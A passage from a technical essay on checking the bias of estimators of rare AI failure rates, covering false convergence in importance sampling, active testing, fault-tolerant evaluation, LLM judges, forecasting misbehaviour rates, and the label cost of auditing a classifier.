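On the third circuit, OPT settled at a value nearly 800 times too low, and the stopping rule did not detect the error. Xing and colleagues call this false convergence. The direct count included about 617 failures, so its relative standard error was only 4%. Another method, MNIS, met the stopping rule with an estimate 24.5% too low on a circuit with 864 varying quantities.

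Xing and colleagues' own method stayed within 5.9% of the direct count on all five circuits. Its reported error of 0.1% on one of them means little, because the direct count there had a standard error of nearly 5%. But the evidence against OPT is very strong, and even a small direct count would have shown that its estimate was wrong. At the true rate, 1,000 ordinary simulations would include about nine failures, whereas if OPT's estimate were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing any.

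### Four times the data

Another check is to compare estimates made with n and 4n cases. If the bias shrinks as n^(−β), the average estimate moves by

(1 − 4^(−β)) × bias at n

For β = 1/4, the average estimate moves by 29% of the bias. A fixed bias has β = 0, so the average estimate doesn't move.

Random error makes the movement hard to see. If the sampling error at n is s, the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of

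√(s² + s²/4) ≈ 1.12s

When β = 1/4, the bias at n must be about 7.6 times s to stand out by two standard errors. A bias that large already makes up 98% of the mean squared error. Averaging over many repetitions at each size makes the check more sensitive but requires more data.

The evaluator also has to quadruple the data that cause the bias, because adding unlabelled inputs will not change a bias that comes from the classifier's training set.

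The comparison is much more informative when the true value is known. In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) estimated the accuracy of AI models on datasets that were already fully labeled. They compared random sampling with active testing, which selects the cases predicted to be most informative, and ran each method 100 times.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, increasing the number of labels from 20 to 80 cut the root mean squared error of random sampling from 0.098 to 0.050, almost exactly the halving expected in theory. The error of active testing fell only from 0.089 to 0.074. The reported significance levels imply that bias made up more than 95% of active testing's mean squared error at both label counts. Despite this bias, active testing still had the lower error at 20 labels.

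### Fault-tolerant evaluation

Zhu and colleagues argue that the two usual ways to judge an estimator can mislead when its variance is low. Root mean squared error can stay the same while bias replaces variance. When they estimated a text classifier's accuracy on the 20 Newsgroups dataset, active testing had an error of 0.034 with both 20 and 80 labels, but the significance levels imply that its bias grew from about 0.007 to 0.018.

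A significance test has the opposite weakness. It divides the average error over R repeated runs by its standard error, which shrinks as the estimator's variance falls or R rises. With enough runs, even a trivial bias becomes significant. At 20 labels, active testing's bias was significant (p = 0.044), although it made up only about 4% of the mean squared error. Across ten datasets and three label budgets, the preferred method depended on which of the two measures was used in 22 of 30 comparisons.

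Zhu and colleagues propose a test with a tolerance ε. An estimator passes if

|average estimate − true value| + t·s/√R < ε

where s is the standard deviation of single estimates and t is a constant, about 1.66 for 100 runs at the 5% level. An estimator can therefore pass with a small bias, and more runs make it easier to show that the bias is small.

They describe ε as a limit on both bias and variance, but it does not limit how much individual estimates vary. An unbiased estimator with s = 0.1 passes at ε = 0.02 after 100 runs, although a single estimate is typically off by 0.1. Their automatic procedure sets ε to δ + t·s/√R, where δ is a chosen margin. The t·s/√R terms then cancel, so the test only checks whether the observed bias is below δ.

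The test helps decide whether a method's bias on a benchmark is small enough to ignore. Evaluators can't run it on a new system, because it needs the true value. An evaluator who will make only one estimate should still look at the root mean squared error, with bias and variance reported separately.

### Cases where the answer is known

An evaluator can test a method on failures common enough to count before using it on rarer ones. The test catches programming errors and some false assumptions, but the bias may be different for rare failures. OPT did well on two circuits but failed badly on a third, where failures were only slightly rarer.

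A judge that is equally accurate on failures and non-failures gives a simpler example, because its false positives and false negatives cancel at a failure rate of 50%. In simulations of such judges, Chen and colleagues found that intervals computed from the raw verdicts had close to their stated coverage at 50%, but missed the true value far too often at other rates. A judge that is right 90% of the time would pass a test at 50%, but its raw verdicts would give an estimate of about 10% when the true rate is 0.1%.

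A developer can also test a forecasting method on a model that is already in use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own past conversations and compared the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in the real responses. The model and conversations were the same, so any difference beyond sampling noise came from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's responses in older conversations to measure the effect of changes in what users ask.

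The two errors sometimes had opposite signs and partly cancelled. Without the environment's error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This check is one of the most practical ways to find a bias early because a developer could run it on the current model before releasing its successor, but it can't detect a bias in the grader.

A simple baseline can also point to a bias. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate than this baseline for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The researchers suggest that their method has a fixed bias, which matters most when the real change is small.

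### Methods with different assumptions

If two estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, at least one is biased. On the circuit where OPT failed, six of the eight importance-sampling methods gave estimates between 0.0068 and 0.0127. The other two were OPT and a method whose estimate was 97% too low. An engineer who ran all eight would have had good reason to distrust those two, even without a direct count.

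Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, because they can share a bias. In Fiedler's biology test, the raw verdicts and the shared-rate correction both gave the difference the wrong sign. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave the right sign, but its interval ran from 5.9 to 23.7 points. The true difference was 4.8 points, which was outside all three intervals, so choosing between them would not have helped.

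Comparing a judge's J on the two systems, as Fiedler recommends, can also miss a large error. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, so using the same error rates for both systems looked acceptable. Yet the corrected estimate was −8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0, when the true difference was 0.3. Fiedler therefore treats these checks as warnings and does not take a pass as proof that an estimate is sound.

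### The cost of an audit

The most direct check on a classifier is to label a random sample of deployment inputs and measure its average error. As in prediction-powered inference, the variance of that error is P(wrong), the probability that the classifier is wrong, minus the squared bias. When the squared bias is small by comparison, measuring the bias with a standard error of b takes

n ≈ P(wrong)/b²

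verified labels. In the running case P(wrong) is about 0.01, so b = 0.0001 takes about a million labels. Direct counting reaches the same standard error with about 100,000.

Untuned prediction-powered inference also needed a million labels, because it subtracts the same measured bias. An evaluator who has done the audit can therefore correct the estimate without collecting more labels.

An audit needs far fewer labels when the classifier is more precise. If the false-positive rate is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, P(wrong) is 0.0002 and the audit takes about 20,000 labels, a fifth as many as direct counting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that correcting the estimate from a sufficiently accurate judge can give a lower variance than using human labels alone.

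Detecting a very large bias takes few labels, even with the original classifier. Its flagged rate is 0.0099 too high, and labeling 400 random inputs estimates this bias with a standard error of 0.005. The sample would include about four false alarms and probably no failures, which is enough to suggest that most flags are wrong. Detecting missed failures takes many more labels because only one input in 10,000 is a missed failure. Finding ten would take about 100,000 labels.

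An audit also requires correct labels and randomly selected cases. If reviewers make the same mistakes as the classifier, the audit will not reveal them.

### Choosing a method with 20,000 labels

The table sets out the main approaches, with a check for each that an evaluator can make before release.

| Approach | How the error shrinks | Main source of bias | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | n^(−1/2) | Labelled cases unlike deployment | Confirm that selection was random |
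| Importance sampling | n^(−1/2) | Failure modes the proposal misses | Inspect the weights and count failures in an ordinary sample |
| Averaging flags or scores | Stops at a bias floor | False alarms and missed failures | Label a random sample |
| Correcting with random labels | n^(−1/2) | Error rates borrowed from another system | Measure J on each system |
| Extrapolating from high scores | Usually slower than n^(−1/2) | A curved tail or a missing failure mode | Forecast a larger held-out set |
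| Calculating from the weights | No sampling error | Dependence that the calculation leaves out | Compare with sampling where failures are common |

Suppose an evaluator thinks θ is near 0.0001. They have ten million unlabelled inputs and enough money for 20,000 verified labels. As in the running case, the classifier has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01.

Direct counting would find about two failures on average, with a relative standard error of 71%, and would find none 14% of the time. It assumes only that the sample is random and the labels are right.

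Averaging the flags on all ten million inputs would give 0.0101, about a hundred times too high, with a standard error of only 0.3% of that estimate. The estimate would be right only if there were as many false alarms as missed failures.

Tuned prediction-powered inference would remove less than 1% of the variance of direct counting, because fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. If the false-positive rate were 0.0001, it would reduce the relative standard error to 54%. The method needs labels from a random sample and a weight chosen in advance, since two failures are too few to estimate the weight.

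Importance sampling with an altered copy of the system could do far better. If half the draws are failures and the failures' weights have a standard deviation three times their mean, 20,000 labels give a relative standard error of 3%. But this relies on the altered copy producing every important kind of failure.

Extrapolation relies on the tail staying straight, and in the better tests on language models it has typically been off by a factor of two to six. It is also hard to justify here because the ten million inputs already contain about 1,000 failures, and the difficulty is finding them.

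**Calculating θ from the weights** of a large trained model is not yet possible, because it would require an explanation of the network that nobody has.

Labelling flagged inputs at a higher rate is probably the best choice for an evaluator who doesn't want to rely on an altered copy. The best split is about 4,600 flagged and 15,400 unflagged inputs, chosen at random within each group. This gives an unbiased estimate with a relative standard error of 29%.

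The flagged sample would include about 41 failures, but there is an 86% chance that the unflagged sample would include none. The estimate would then be about 0.00009, with an apparent standard error of about 15% that would not account for any failures the classifier missed. By the 3/n rule, those failures could add as much as 0.00019 to θ. A reasonable range to report for θ would be about 0.00006 to 0.0003.

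Labelling only flagged inputs would reduce the root mean squared error to about 12% of θ, if the recall really is 0.9. The evaluator could correct for the missed failures using a recall measured on deliberate attacks, but recall on ordinary traffic might differ. Finding even ten missed failures in ordinary traffic would take about a million labels, as many as it would take to estimate θ to within 10% by direct counting.
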